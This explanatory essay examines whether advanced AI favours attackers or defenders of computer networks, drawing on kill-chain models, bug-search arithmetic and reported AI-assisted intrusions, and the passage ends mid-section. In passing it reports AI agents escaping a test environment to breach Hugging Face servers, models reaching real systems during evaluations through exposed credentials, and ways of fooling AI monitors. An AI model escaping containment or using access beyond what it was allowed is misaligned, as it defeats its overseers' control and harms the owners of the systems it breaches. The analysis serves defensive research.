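# The offense-defense balance in network security between advanced AI systems, and why it is hard to predict

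## How an attack on a computer network proceeds and how it is stopped

A computer network is a set of machines that exchange data. In a typical company, these are the staff's laptops, the file and mail servers, and the equipment that links them to the internet. Network security means letting the right people use those machines and keeping everyone else out. The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources a defender needs, for each unit an attacker uses, to keep the attacker from a stated goal. AI systems can now do part of the work on both sides. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) ask which side will benefit more, a question on which specialists disagree.

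Most accounts of an attack divide it into stages. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) takes the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine and lists seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists fifteen goals that an attacker may pursue during an attack. The two lists divide much the same events differently. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, sorts defenders' work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

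### An invented intrusion

The victim is a distributor of laboratory supplies with 400 employees. The attackers are three criminals who want a ransom.

The attackers start with reconnaissance, collecting information about the company that they can use later. The company's website names its department heads, a conference programme shows the format of its email addresses, and a scan of its internet addresses finds a remote-access gateway, the machine through which staff log in from home. The company can do little to prevent most of this. It can switch off services it does not need and set its firewall, which filters network connections, to refuse traffic from countries where it has no staff. It also needs an accurate list of its hardware and software because, as NIST points out, attackers often get in through these.

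The gateway runs a program that copies part of each login request into memory without checking how long that part is. A request that is too long spills over into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one makes the gateway run the sender's instructions. A mistake in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid is called a vulnerability, or flaw. The definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* include weak procedures and, in one version, hardware. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* counts any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, including bad configuration.

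To use the flaw, the attackers need an exploit, which is a working method or program for taking advantage of it. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the flaw, the exploit and the attack. The distinction between flaw and exploit matters because people can know of a flaw long before anyone has a working exploit. A flaw that the product's maker does not yet know of is called a zero-day. When the maker learns of the flaw, it normally writes and publishes a patch, a corrected version of the faulty part. The flaw is then called an n-day, and it remains exploitable on every machine where nobody has installed the patch.

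In the example, the maker published its patch nine days ago. The company's administrator has put off installing it until the weekend, because installing the patch will disconnect everyone who works from home. The attackers have also read the patch announcement, and they send their exploit on a Thursday.

Real cases follow this pattern at a much larger scale. In 2026, security firms found critical flaws, with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. After the disclosure on 21 October, the web security company Cloudflare saw hacking attempts surge into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. It is unclear whether the attackers also used AI.

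Installing the patch would have removed the flaw from the distributor's gateway. Without the patch, the company could still have blocked the exploit with a memory protection that prevents instructions from running in areas reserved for data, or detected it with software that monitors the gateway for unusual behaviour.

It did none of these, so the exploit installs a backdoor, a small program that lets the attackers back in even after a restart. The backdoor contacts a server that the attackers control and fetches their commands. Hutchins and colleagues call this stage command and control, and it gives the defender another chance to stop the attack. A gateway sending traffic to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning is easy to notice if someone is monitoring the network. The company can then block the address or redirect the traffic to a machine of its own.

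So far the attackers can do only what the gateway program is allowed to do, and they want more privileges. NIST's *privilege* defines a privilege as a right that gives its holder access to something otherwise restricted. An administrator's privileges would let the attackers change almost any machine in the company. They could look for a second flaw, but they find an easier route, a maintenance script with an administrator's password written into it. A password is a credential, which one of NIST's several definitions describes as evidence of a person's right to credit or authority. In practice, a credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, including the session tokens that keep a user logged in and the signing keys that prove where a message or program came from. The company should have kept the password out of the script and given that account rights only on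 the gateway.

The attackers use the password to log in to the file server, and from there to the server that holds everybody's accounts. MITRE calls this lateral movement. Each machine lets them in because the username and password are correct, so there is nothing for a patch to fix. The defender can still contain the intrusion if the network has barriers between its parts and somebody is ready to disconnect a suspect machine quickly. The company can also plant decoys, such as a file of fake passwords that no employee has a reason to open. Anyone who tries one of these passwords sets off an alarm.

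AI attackers have so far been less reliable at these middle stages than at first entry. The Straits Times reports that the security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten frontier models and published the results in August 2026. All ten broke into the test system, but at least half had trouble stealing log-in details and moving between systems consistently. Another security company, Horizon3, found that 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. However, Ensign called the first entry a trivial task, and Horizon3's chief executive concedes that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy. Both companies also tested models from a single summer.

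On the eleventh day the attackers copy the customer database and the payroll out of the network (exfiltration, in MITRE's list). Then they encrypt the distributor's files and demand money for the key. Defenders may spot the copying in logs while it is under way, and a cap on outgoing traffic slows it down. Once the files are encrypted, the remaining defense is to restore them from a backup. NIST advises keeping at least one frequently updated backup offline, where ransomware cannot reach it, and testing that it works. With such a backup the distributor can be shipping orders again within days, but the attackers still have their copies of the customer database and the payroll.

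Eleven days is slow for 2026. Enikos' *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays an account by David Kennedy, a security specialist and former hacker for the US National Security Agency, of an attack in which more than thirty AI agents took fourteen minutes to overrun a company's defences, steal its data and lock its files for ransom. The account is secondhand and comes from one person. If it is roughly right, a defence that relies on someone noticing an alarm and making a phone call would have come too late.

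### Whether the attacker needs one success or seven

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) restates an old security saying: attackers need only one vulnerability, while defenders must secure every asset and entry point. It adds that this imbalance has historically favoured attackers. Hutchins and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that an intruder has to complete every stage of an attack and one working countermeasure stops the attack, so attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

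The disagreement depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and whether failed attempts affect later ones. Suppose an attacker has a 0.8 probability of passing each of the seven stages, and the stages are independent. The chance of passing all seven is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%, so a single attempt usually fails. If the attacker makes twenty attempts with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.21)^20, or about 99%. Layers of defence therefore work badly against an attacker who keeps trying, as long as failed attempts don't make later ones less likely to succeed.

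Hutchins and colleagues argue that a failed intrusion can help the defender stop later ones, because it leaves traces, such as an internet address, a file or a habit of working, from which the defender can build countermeasures. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery of the attack and find that it contains an exploit for an unknown flaw. In March the group changes its packaging and delivery and gets past the December measures, but it reuses the exploit, so the defenders have at least one countermeasure in place. By June they have several layers of countermeasures ready.

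Defenders can learn from failed attacks because attackers reuse their tools, which are expensive to replace. AI could make new tools cheaper. The National Academies warn of attack agents that "rapidly mutate tactics at machine speed", and an attacker who uses new tools for every attempt leaves much less for the defender to recognise. AI could equally help defenders study traces that their staff never have time to read. How much defenders can still learn from failed attacks depends on whether the cost of building new tools falls faster than the cost of studying traces.

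### Software, hardware and credentials

The distributor's attackers came in through a flaw in software. Two other routes could have taken them to the same payroll.

Attackers can also exploit a fault in hardware. Suppose the distributor rents space on a cloud provider's computer, and the attackers rent space on the same machine. If the processor leaks traces of one customer's data to another, the attackers can read the distributor's passwords even if every program on the machine works as intended. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* includes attacks on unknown flaws in hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) as well as in ordinary programs. Hardware faults can be harder to repair than software faults, because the repair may require replacing the processor. Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct doesn't protect against them, because the proof assumes that the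 hardware works correctly.

The other way in is to use someone else's valid credential. An employee types her password into a convincing copy of the company's login page, and the attackers log in as her. This works even if the gateway is fully patched and the processor has no flaws. The company can cancel the credential, limit what it gives access to, and watch for signs of misuse, such as the employee appearing to work from two countries at once. This route matters a good deal for AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, and that in most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

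An intrusion often combines several routes, as in the invented example, where the attacker used a software flaw and then a password found in a script. Closing one route completely would therefore make the attack harder but might not stop it.

### Which side has the AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models that run as agents. A person gives the system a goal, and the system runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses its next command. "Competing advanced AI systems" can refer to three situations, and an argument about the balance goes wrong when it switches between them.

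In the first situation, attackers have AI and the defenders are people with conventional tools. Much of the public evidence comes from something close to this. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes growing evidence, drawn from AI companies' analyses, that AI is being used in real cyberattacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the October additions to MITRE's catalogue. In November, according to Enikos, the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool that connects commercial models to hacking software. The operators supply the targets and the tool works out how to reach them. The FBI says that hackers who used it stole the details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Reports like these seldom describe what AI the victims had,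 so they show what attackers with AI can do but provide little evidence about what would have stopped them.

AI defenders could also face human attackers. Guo and colleagues recount that in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found and patched previously unknown flaws in real software. If a distributor's supplier had used such a system, the distributor's gateway might have had no flaw to begin with. But the competition doesn't show whether AI systems can catch an intruder who already has a password.

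Matched systems are an attacking and a defending AI of about equal ability and resources. They can still change the balance between offense and defense, because the two sides use the same ability for different tasks. The attackers' agent loses little when an exploit fails, but if the distributor's agent installs a patch badly, 400 people can't work. Martin reports a similar warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The balance could also shift toward the defender, whose agent may read the company's own code and logs before any attacker gets near them.

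The answer can therefore differ between the three situations. AI attackers could overwhelm human defenders but still lose to equally capable AI defenders. All three situations can also exist at once, since a large bank and a small clinic will not acquire the same defences at the same time.

The question is whether attackers or defenders of computer networks gain more, and by how much, when both have advanced AI. Power stations, payment systems and hospitals depend on these networks, and the National Academies note that AI is becoming part of the systems behind energy, finance and health care. MITRE's October additions include campaigns against American water utilities. AI laboratories depend on networks too. According to Enikos, about 700 AI agents escaped from a test environment and breached the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. An intruder who copies a laboratory's most capable model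 can use it in the next intrusion, which may quickly upset an even balance between attacker and defender.

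## What the offense-defense balance measures

Political scientists first developed the idea of an offense-defense balance for armies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) credits it to Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to go to war. When territory is easier to take than to hold, a nervous state has a reason to strike first, and its neighbours have a reason to fear that it will. Each state can make itself safe without threatening the others much if defense is easier.

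The theory covers two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state is better off attacking or waiting, given the forces it already has. Defining the balance as what a defender must spend for each unit an attacker spends addresses only the first question.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Lohn cites an old rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times the size of the army it attacks, which makes Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio 3. The definition used here inverts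 this ratio, so the same rule gives one third, and a higher number is worse for the defender.

For computer networks, many officials and scholars believe that the attacker has the advantage, though Lohn finds no consensus.

### The ratio and what it depends on

Take one attacker, one target and one goal, such as copying the payroll. Let A be what the attacker spends, and let D(A) be the least the defender can spend and still keep the attacker's chance of success below some tolerable level, say 5% a year. Then

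balance = D(A) / A

Above 1, the defender has to outspend the attacker. Below 1, the attacker has to outspend the defender.

The formula's result depends on the attacker's budget, the attacker's goal and the risk the defender will tolerate. In an invented example, the distributor of laboratory supplies needs $40,000 a year to keep out criminals with a budget of $10,000, so the balance is 4. Against a group with $1 million, it might need $500,000, which makes the balance 0.5. The company would be at a disadvantage against the small budget and have an advantage against the large one. Whether real networks behave like this as both sides spend more depends largely on how many flaws are left to find. Changing the attacker's goal from copying the payroll to shutting down the warehouse would also change both numbers, as would lowering the tolerable risk from 5% to 1%.

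Costs are also only part of what matters to people deciding whether to attack. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measurement must include the value of an operation to both sides. Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's. She concludes that the balance is meaningful only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Lohn adds that people use the term for the amount of damage attacks do, the power to coerce another state, and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable, and prefers to ask which way AI will move the balance from wherever it stands now.

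### A phone maker, a small hospital and an air-gapped plant

An attacker who wants to read the messages on one journalist's phone without her noticing probably needs a zero-day, because known tools rarely work against a target like this. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) names zero-days in Apple's iOS among the most prized vulnerabilities. Suppose the exploit costs $2 million and the phone's maker spends $1 billion a year securing a billion phones (these figures are also invented). Dividing the company's whole budget by the attacker's gives 500, which seems to show a large advantage for the attacker. Dividing the one dollar spent per phone by the attacker's budget gives one two-millionth, which seems to show a large advantage for the defender. Neither ratio is the offense-defense balance, because neither uses the least the company could have spent to stop this attack.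 The two results differ so much because one patch protects every phone, and one exploit threatens every phone until the patch arrives. Anyone quoting a ratio for such a company therefore has to say whether the goal is one phone or all of them.

A small hospital has no security staff overnight, and, as Lohn notes, a criminal with ransomware can choose the hospital with the worst defenses. The need for skilled labour has so far limited the number of these attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on poorly resourced organisations, cites Ablon and Bogart's (2017) finding that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average. If AI does that work, A in the formula falls and attackers can launch many more attacks. An attack that used to cost $20,000 in labour might cost $2,000, and if the hospital still needs $60,000 to stop it, the balance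 goes from 3 to 30.

AI could lower the hospital's costs too. Lohn thinks that widely available AI with the skill of a human expert would let small organisations configure their defenses about as well as large companies do. Small organisations might then become harder targets than large companies, since they have fewer machines to attack. The hospital can also aim to keep treating patients during an attack instead of keeping every patient record secret, which is expensive. This more modest goal may take little more than good backups and staff who know how to work on paper.

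An air-gapped plant keeps its control computers off every outside network. The best-studied attack on such a plant is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program of US and Israeli design that hit Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions. According to the Belfer Center brief, intelligence was the main expense. To sabotage a centrifuge, the attackers had to know the settings that controlled its pressure, and engineers tend to pass on such knowledge without writing it down. The attack set the Iranian programme back by less than three months.

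Iran spent tens of millions of dollars and the attackers spent hundreds of millions, a ratio of roughly one tenth. This ratio is not a reliable measure of the balance, because Iran's spending did not keep the attackers out, and we don't know how much Iran would have needed to spend to do so. An attack can also be worthwhile even when it costs more than the defence, and this one may have been. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion, more than the attack cost.

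In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe separates the goals of spying and temporary disruption from degradation, meaning lasting damage to how an information system works. He argues that degradation requires so much skill and expertise that the balance of effort and benefit favours the defender. AI might reduce some of this effort. Lohn suggests that an AI agent could have more expertise in specialised control systems than most human hackers, and could make decisions inside a plant where it cannot receive instructions. However, the agent would have to run on computers already in the plant, which limits how capable a model the attacker can send.

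Stuxnet also shows how hard the offense-defense balance is to measure. Lohn reports that cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's work, thought that public breaches and war games could supply usable probabilities. Slayton replied that many breaches stay secret, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. She had also asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. The organisers had not counted, and the one she asked did not think the exercise was realistic enough to provide good data. Attempts by AI agents are easier to count, because a test can log every command they run, but using AI agents does not make a test network any more like a company with 400 employees.

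### "The attacker needs one hole"

Despite these difficulties, people make general claims about who has the advantage, and much of the time they rely on one of two short arguments. The old saying that attackers need only one vulnerability has five premises:

1. The network has many entry points.
2. Each has some chance of being open.
3. These chances are independent.
4. The attacker can find the open one cheaply.
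5. One opening is enough to reach the goal.

If a defender has a 99% chance of closing each of 200 entry points, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are closed is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that at least one is open is therefore about 87%.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the entry points being independent. A real company buys its laptops in batches and copies one set of settings onto all of them, so the same mistake appears on many machines. If the 200 entry points form 20 groups of ten identical machines, the chance that at least one is open falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If all 200 are identical, it falls to 1%. The expected number of open entry points is two in all three cases, but a company with independent machines usually has a couple open, while one with identical machines almost always has none and occasionally has all 200.

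Using identical machines seems to help a single company but put companies as a whole at greater risk. Lohn points to the Log4j and Heartbleed vulnerabilities, which were flaws in software that many systems relied on. An attacker who doesn't care which company to target can wait for a flaw like that. AI could make this worse, because a few AI systems that write most of the world's code may repeat the same weakness everywhere. But developers could instruct those systems to vary their designs, which Lohn thinks might be enough to reduce the risk.

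Independence matters just as much when AI systems search for flaws. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that finds and closes a million possible ways in, and a weak attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool, and the million make up 99.9% of it, the chance that the defender has closed all thousand of the attacker's finds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker then has about a 63% chance of at least one way in. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no way in. Large numbers alone don't show which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how similar the two systems' searches are.

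The fifth premise often fails. Lohn points out that within any one campaign the attacker still has to get past the full set of defenses. Heartbleed was an exception because websites kept users' private information on the same servers that every user was supposed to reach, so attackers could read other users' information directly.

### "The intruder must stay unseen at every step"

The opposing argument, adapted from Hutchins and colleagues, is that a single alarm can stop an attacker who is already inside. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has a 5% chance of detection, 0.95^10, or about 60%, of intrusions go undetected. With a 20% chance of detection at each step, the figure drops to about 11%.

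The two arguments can both be right, because one is about whether the intruder has an opening and the other is about whether it stays unseen. If the chance of an opening is 87% and the chance of staying unseen is 60%, the intruder succeeds about 52% of the time. If the chance of staying unseen is 11% instead, it succeeds about 9% of the time. With these numbers, better monitoring reduces the intruder's success far more than closing a few more openings would.

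This arithmetic also assumes that detection at each step is independent, and when it isn't, the attacker usually benefits. Suppose half of all intruders use noisy tools, which the monitoring software catches 40% of the time at each step, while the other half behave so much like ordinary employees that it never catches them. The average detection rate at the first step is still 20%. But after ten steps, the software has caught nearly all the noisy intruders and none of the quiet ones, so about 50% of intrusions go undetected, rather than the 11% a defender would calculate by applying the average rate at every step.

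AI monitoring could have blind spots of this kind. Lohn notes that attackers can craft patterns that make an AI model miss what is there, and that making models more capable has historically increased the number of ways to fool them. Since many companies buy their monitoring from the same few suppliers, a trick that works at one step in one company may work at every step in thousands of them. Dependence between steps can also help the defender. A strange login that doesn't quite trigger an alarm may still make an administrator look harder at whatever happens next.

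The argument also holds only if someone acts on the alarm in time. In the fourteen-minute attack that David Kennedy described, an alarm at the third step would have helped only if a machine had responded to it. Lohn suggests that defenders can gain time by adding delays, such as requiring a person to approve large file transfers or disk encryption. These delays also make honest employees wait.

### Lohn's forty-four effects

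One could try to work out how AI changes every argument of this kind and then add up the results. Lohn came close to completing the first step. He collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, then added 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had compiled. He considered how AI would affect each of them at several levels of ability, from today's error-prone assistants to systems limited only by mathematics and physics. He identified 44 ways in which AI may change cyber conflict, but did not reach a single answer about who gains.

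Many of AI's effects on network security work against each other. AI will produce more code for defenders to protect, but it may also help maintainers understand complicated old systems. Replacing employees with AI removes people who fall for tricks, but it also adds components that attackers can manipulate, and it may leave nobody who knows how to run systems manually after an attack.

Computing power favours the defender inside its own network. The defender can run the largest model it can afford there and scan a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder has to use a small model or send the data out, and either may reveal the intrusion. But the attacker doesn't have this disadvantage with open-source software, because it can download the code and search it for flaws on its own machines.

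Greater speed could also help or hurt defenders. Attackers already exploit newly disclosed flaws quickly, while defenders are often slow to install fixes, so Lohn thinks defenders may have more to gain from going faster. They also have more to lose from a mistake. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights.

The catalogue is a useful check on arguments from a single effect. It can't show which side gains, because Lohn does not estimate the size of each effect, and one large effect could outweigh forty small ones. He describes the evaluations as preliminary and says that each deserves its own report. "No single answer" is therefore partly a finding about cyber conflict and partly a result of listing effects without weighting them. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, goes a little further in a summary. It says that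 defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the discovery of new flaws, but that this advantage is "far from guaranteed".

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, likewise hold that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. But they also think attacking uses of AI often have a built-in advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. This is the one-hole argument again, and it holds only if the same premises are true.

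### Detection and deception

Maschmeyer argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders depend on detection, which AI does well, and attackers depend on deception, which it does poorly. Language models produce output that resembles their training data. This helps them recognise known kinds of flaw or spot odd behaviour in a log, but it is of little help to an attacker who needs a new trick. The models also make things up, which adds a risk of failure to an operation that may get only one chance.

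He separates efficiency, which is doing more with less, from effectiveness, which is reliably reaching the goal without being caught. He argues that attackers gain mostly efficiency, while defenders gain both. He expects this gap to widen as the stakes rise, because large organisations like the phone maker have more data for their detection systems. Small organisations that cannot afford such systems, like the hospital, will "bear the brunt of AI-empowered attacks".

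In his reading, three cases up to February 2026 mostly fit. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where hackers report flaws, with close to 1,000 reports, but one researcher judged many of them basic. Later that year a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty targets. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, relied almost entirely on known open-source tools, sometimes invented credentials, and succeeded against only a few targets. Then hacktivists used Claude and ChatGPT to take 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They needed more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier human hackers had taken more than fifteen times as much data.

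Whether the campaign against the thirty targets succeeded depends on the attackers' goal. A group that needed one particular target would most likely have failed, as Maschmeyer says, but a group that would accept any of the thirty achieved its goal. The evidence is also thin, because the company reports on the Chinese and Mexican cases lack technical detail, as Maschmeyer himself points out. Undetected intrusions are missing from the record, so the known cases will make AI attackers look less skilled than they are.

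Maschmeyer wrote in April 2026, before that summer's intrusions at Hugging Face and in the evaluations that Martin describes. Nobody guided the Hugging Face agents through a thousand prompts, as someone did in the Mexican case, so the need for human guidance no longer looks like a lasting limit. Maschmeyer also expects most of the damage to fall on soft targets, and an AI company is hardly one. But most of the models in Martin's account got in by basic means, which fits Maschmeyer's claim that AI attackers succeed without much originality. Horizon3's finding that AI models fell for decoys twice as often as human hackers also fits his argument, although a model that is easy to deceive isn't necessarily bad at deceiving others.

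Speed is the more serious problem for the theory, because an intruder who can lock every file in fourteen minutes hardly needs to hide. Maschmeyer's argument still applies to an intruder who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year and has to stay hidden all that time.

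## Whether the supply of software flaws can be used up

Intruders, whether quick or patient, often get in through a flaw in software. AI makes these flaws easier to find for both attackers and defenders. If a program contains few flaws, a defender can use AI to find and fix them all, leaving none for an attacker to find. If it contains a great many, the two sides will mostly find different ones, and the attacker will always have some that the defender has missed.

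Whether a given number of flaws is small depends on how hard attackers and defenders search. For example, ten thousand flaws is a small number for a defender who can find them all, even though it would be large for one who can find only fifty.

### Anderson's million bugs

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) makes an early numerical argument that attackers have the advantage. It supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. In its example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to protect the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

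If the software has a million bugs, testers find one per thousand hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug. Both figures are ten times too high. At one bug per thousand hours, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs in 10 million hours, or 1% of the total, so his chance of having found Paddy's bug is about 1%.

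The slip makes the attacker look weaker than he is. In the paper, Brian finds Paddy's first bug after ten years, by which time Paddy has found nine more. With the corrected figures, Brian has found less than a tenth of all the bugs after ten years, and he still hasn't found about nine of Paddy's ten.

Anderson concludes that even a modestly funded attacker can break anything large and complex. He doesn't ask what happens if both sides do far more testing, but his numbers make it easy to work out. The chance that a given bug escapes D hours of testing is e^(−D/10^9). If Paddy tests for A hours, the expected number of bugs that he has found and Brian hasn't is

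1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−A/10^9)) × e^(−D/10^9)

The table keeps Paddy at one ten-thousandth of Brian's hours and increases both.

| Brian's hours | Paddy's hours | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs only Paddy has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

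When both sides test more, offense gains first and defense gains later. Until Brian, the defender, reaches a billion hours, the extra testing helps Paddy, the attacker, because he finds more bugs and Brian still misses many of them. After that, Brian has found so many bugs that he already knows nearly all the ones Paddy finds. But Brian needs about 6.5 billion hours, 650 times what he started with, to get Paddy back down to one bug that Brian hasn't found.

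In the same model, the offense-defense balance can be measured as the ratio of Brian's testing hours to Paddy's. If Paddy tests for 1,000 hours, Brian needs about 3 billion hours to keep the chance that Paddy finds a bug Brian has missed below 5%, so the balance is about 3 million. If Paddy tests for a million hours, Brian needs about 9.9 billion, and the balance falls to about 9,900. Brian therefore needs only a little more than three times as many hours to match a thousandfold increase in Paddy's testing.

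### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, that Brian fixes each one as soon as he finds it, and that nobody writes new code.

Some real bugs are much harder to find than others. This helps Brian at first, because both sides tend to find the same easy bugs, but it later helps Paddy. If a tenth of the million bugs were ten times harder to find than the rest, Paddy would still have about four bugs that Brian had not found at 10 billion hours, instead of 0.05.

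Fixes also take time, and some bugs are never fixed. Anderson jokes that Brian will send so many bug reports that Microsoft will set its mail program to delete them. A bug that Brian has reported but nobody has fixed is as useful to Paddy as one Brian has never seen. If 1% of the bugs Brian finds stay unfixed, Paddy has about ten usable bugs at 10 billion hours.

New code changes the result most. Suppose programmers add 10,000 bugs a year, about as many as Brian removed in his first year. Paddy, who tests for one ten-thousandth as many hours as Brian, will over time find about one in ten thousand of them first. That gives him about one bug a year, even if both sides increase their testing in proportion. More testing does shorten the time he can use a bug before Brian finds it too. Brian takes 100 years on average to find a given bug at 10 million hours of testing a year, and about five weeks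 at 10 billion.

Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security, but Paddy, the attacker, can cancel that benefit by recruiting a hundred helpers. A single change might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) could do for one common kind of memory error. Or designers can make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Formal verification takes this idea further.

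### Ten flaws and a front line

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find the same rise and fall in a simpler model. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker and the defender search independently. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, the expected number of zero-days for the attacker is

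min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, two units of effort on each side give the attacker 1.6 zero-days, five units give 2.5, eight give 1.6, and ten give none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An army too small to hold its whole border leaves gaps, and the invader can concentrate its troops at one of them. As both armies grow, the invader may at first benefit because it can send a larger force through a gap, but the gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border. France never extended the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications in the east, along the Belgian border, and the German plan in 1940 depended on that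 gap. Cost seems to have been an important reason for the gap, so France might have done better if both sides had had twice as much to spend.

Missile defense works differently, because each interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through on average, and the defender probably can't launch enough interceptors to change that. Defending software is more like defending a border than stopping missiles only if fixing a flaw reliably makes it useless to the attacker. When patches often fail, it is closer to missile defense.

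The model favors the defender in one respect, because it assumes that the last flaw is no harder to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't remove the basic pattern. But diminishing returns can greatly delay the defender's gain, as Brian's 6.5 billion hours show.

Better search tools have the same effect in the model as more investment by both sides. But people search in more varied ways than a highly optimized tool does, so better tools may also lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, which favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. They expect defense to win clearly in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

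The rate at which two parties find the same flaws is thus a clue to how far along the curve they are. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, and that defensive searching therefore achieves little. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart as the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery up to then, and say that it supports Rescorla but isn't conclusive. All of this work concerned searches made before current AI systems. Both models predict low overlap at that level of effort, so finding it doesn't show that overlap stays low when search becomes a thousand times cheaper.

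### Whether cheap intelligence covers everything

In *AI Safety Paradox*, the AI researcher Richard Socher assumes that a system has a large but finite number of attack vectors, or ways in, and that defending against each costs an amount c, which is mostly the price of intelligence. A defender with budget B can then cover B/c of them. If c falls far enough, even without reaching zero, the defender can cover them all. With $1 million, for example, a defender can cover 100,000 attack vectors if each costs $10 or less.

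Socher accepts that attacking is cheaper than defending, but thinks this stops mattering once both costs are close to zero. He also assumes that defenders usually have more money than attackers, but his argument could hold even without that advantage. If Paddy had as many hours as Brian, Brian would need about 14 billion hours, instead of 6.5 billion, to reach the point where Paddy knew of only one bug that Brian had not found. Before then, the number of such bugs would peak at about 250,000.

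*AI Safety Paradox* leaves out this middle period, when costs fall for both sides but cheaper search may help the attacker more for years. Socher says his argument fails if the number of ways in is infinite, or if attackers' costs fall massively while defenders' costs don't. The second could easily happen with software. An attacker mostly needs to find flaws and write exploits, and intelligence is most of the cost of both. A defender also has to fix the flaws without breaking anything, and to know when the search is finished.

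### Sixty-three planted flaws

It is hard to say what share of a program's flaws a search has found without knowing how many there are. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which Guo and colleagues describe, addressed this problem by planting flaws in real open-source software. In the 2025 final, AI systems from seven teams searched and patched this software for about 143 hours with no human help.

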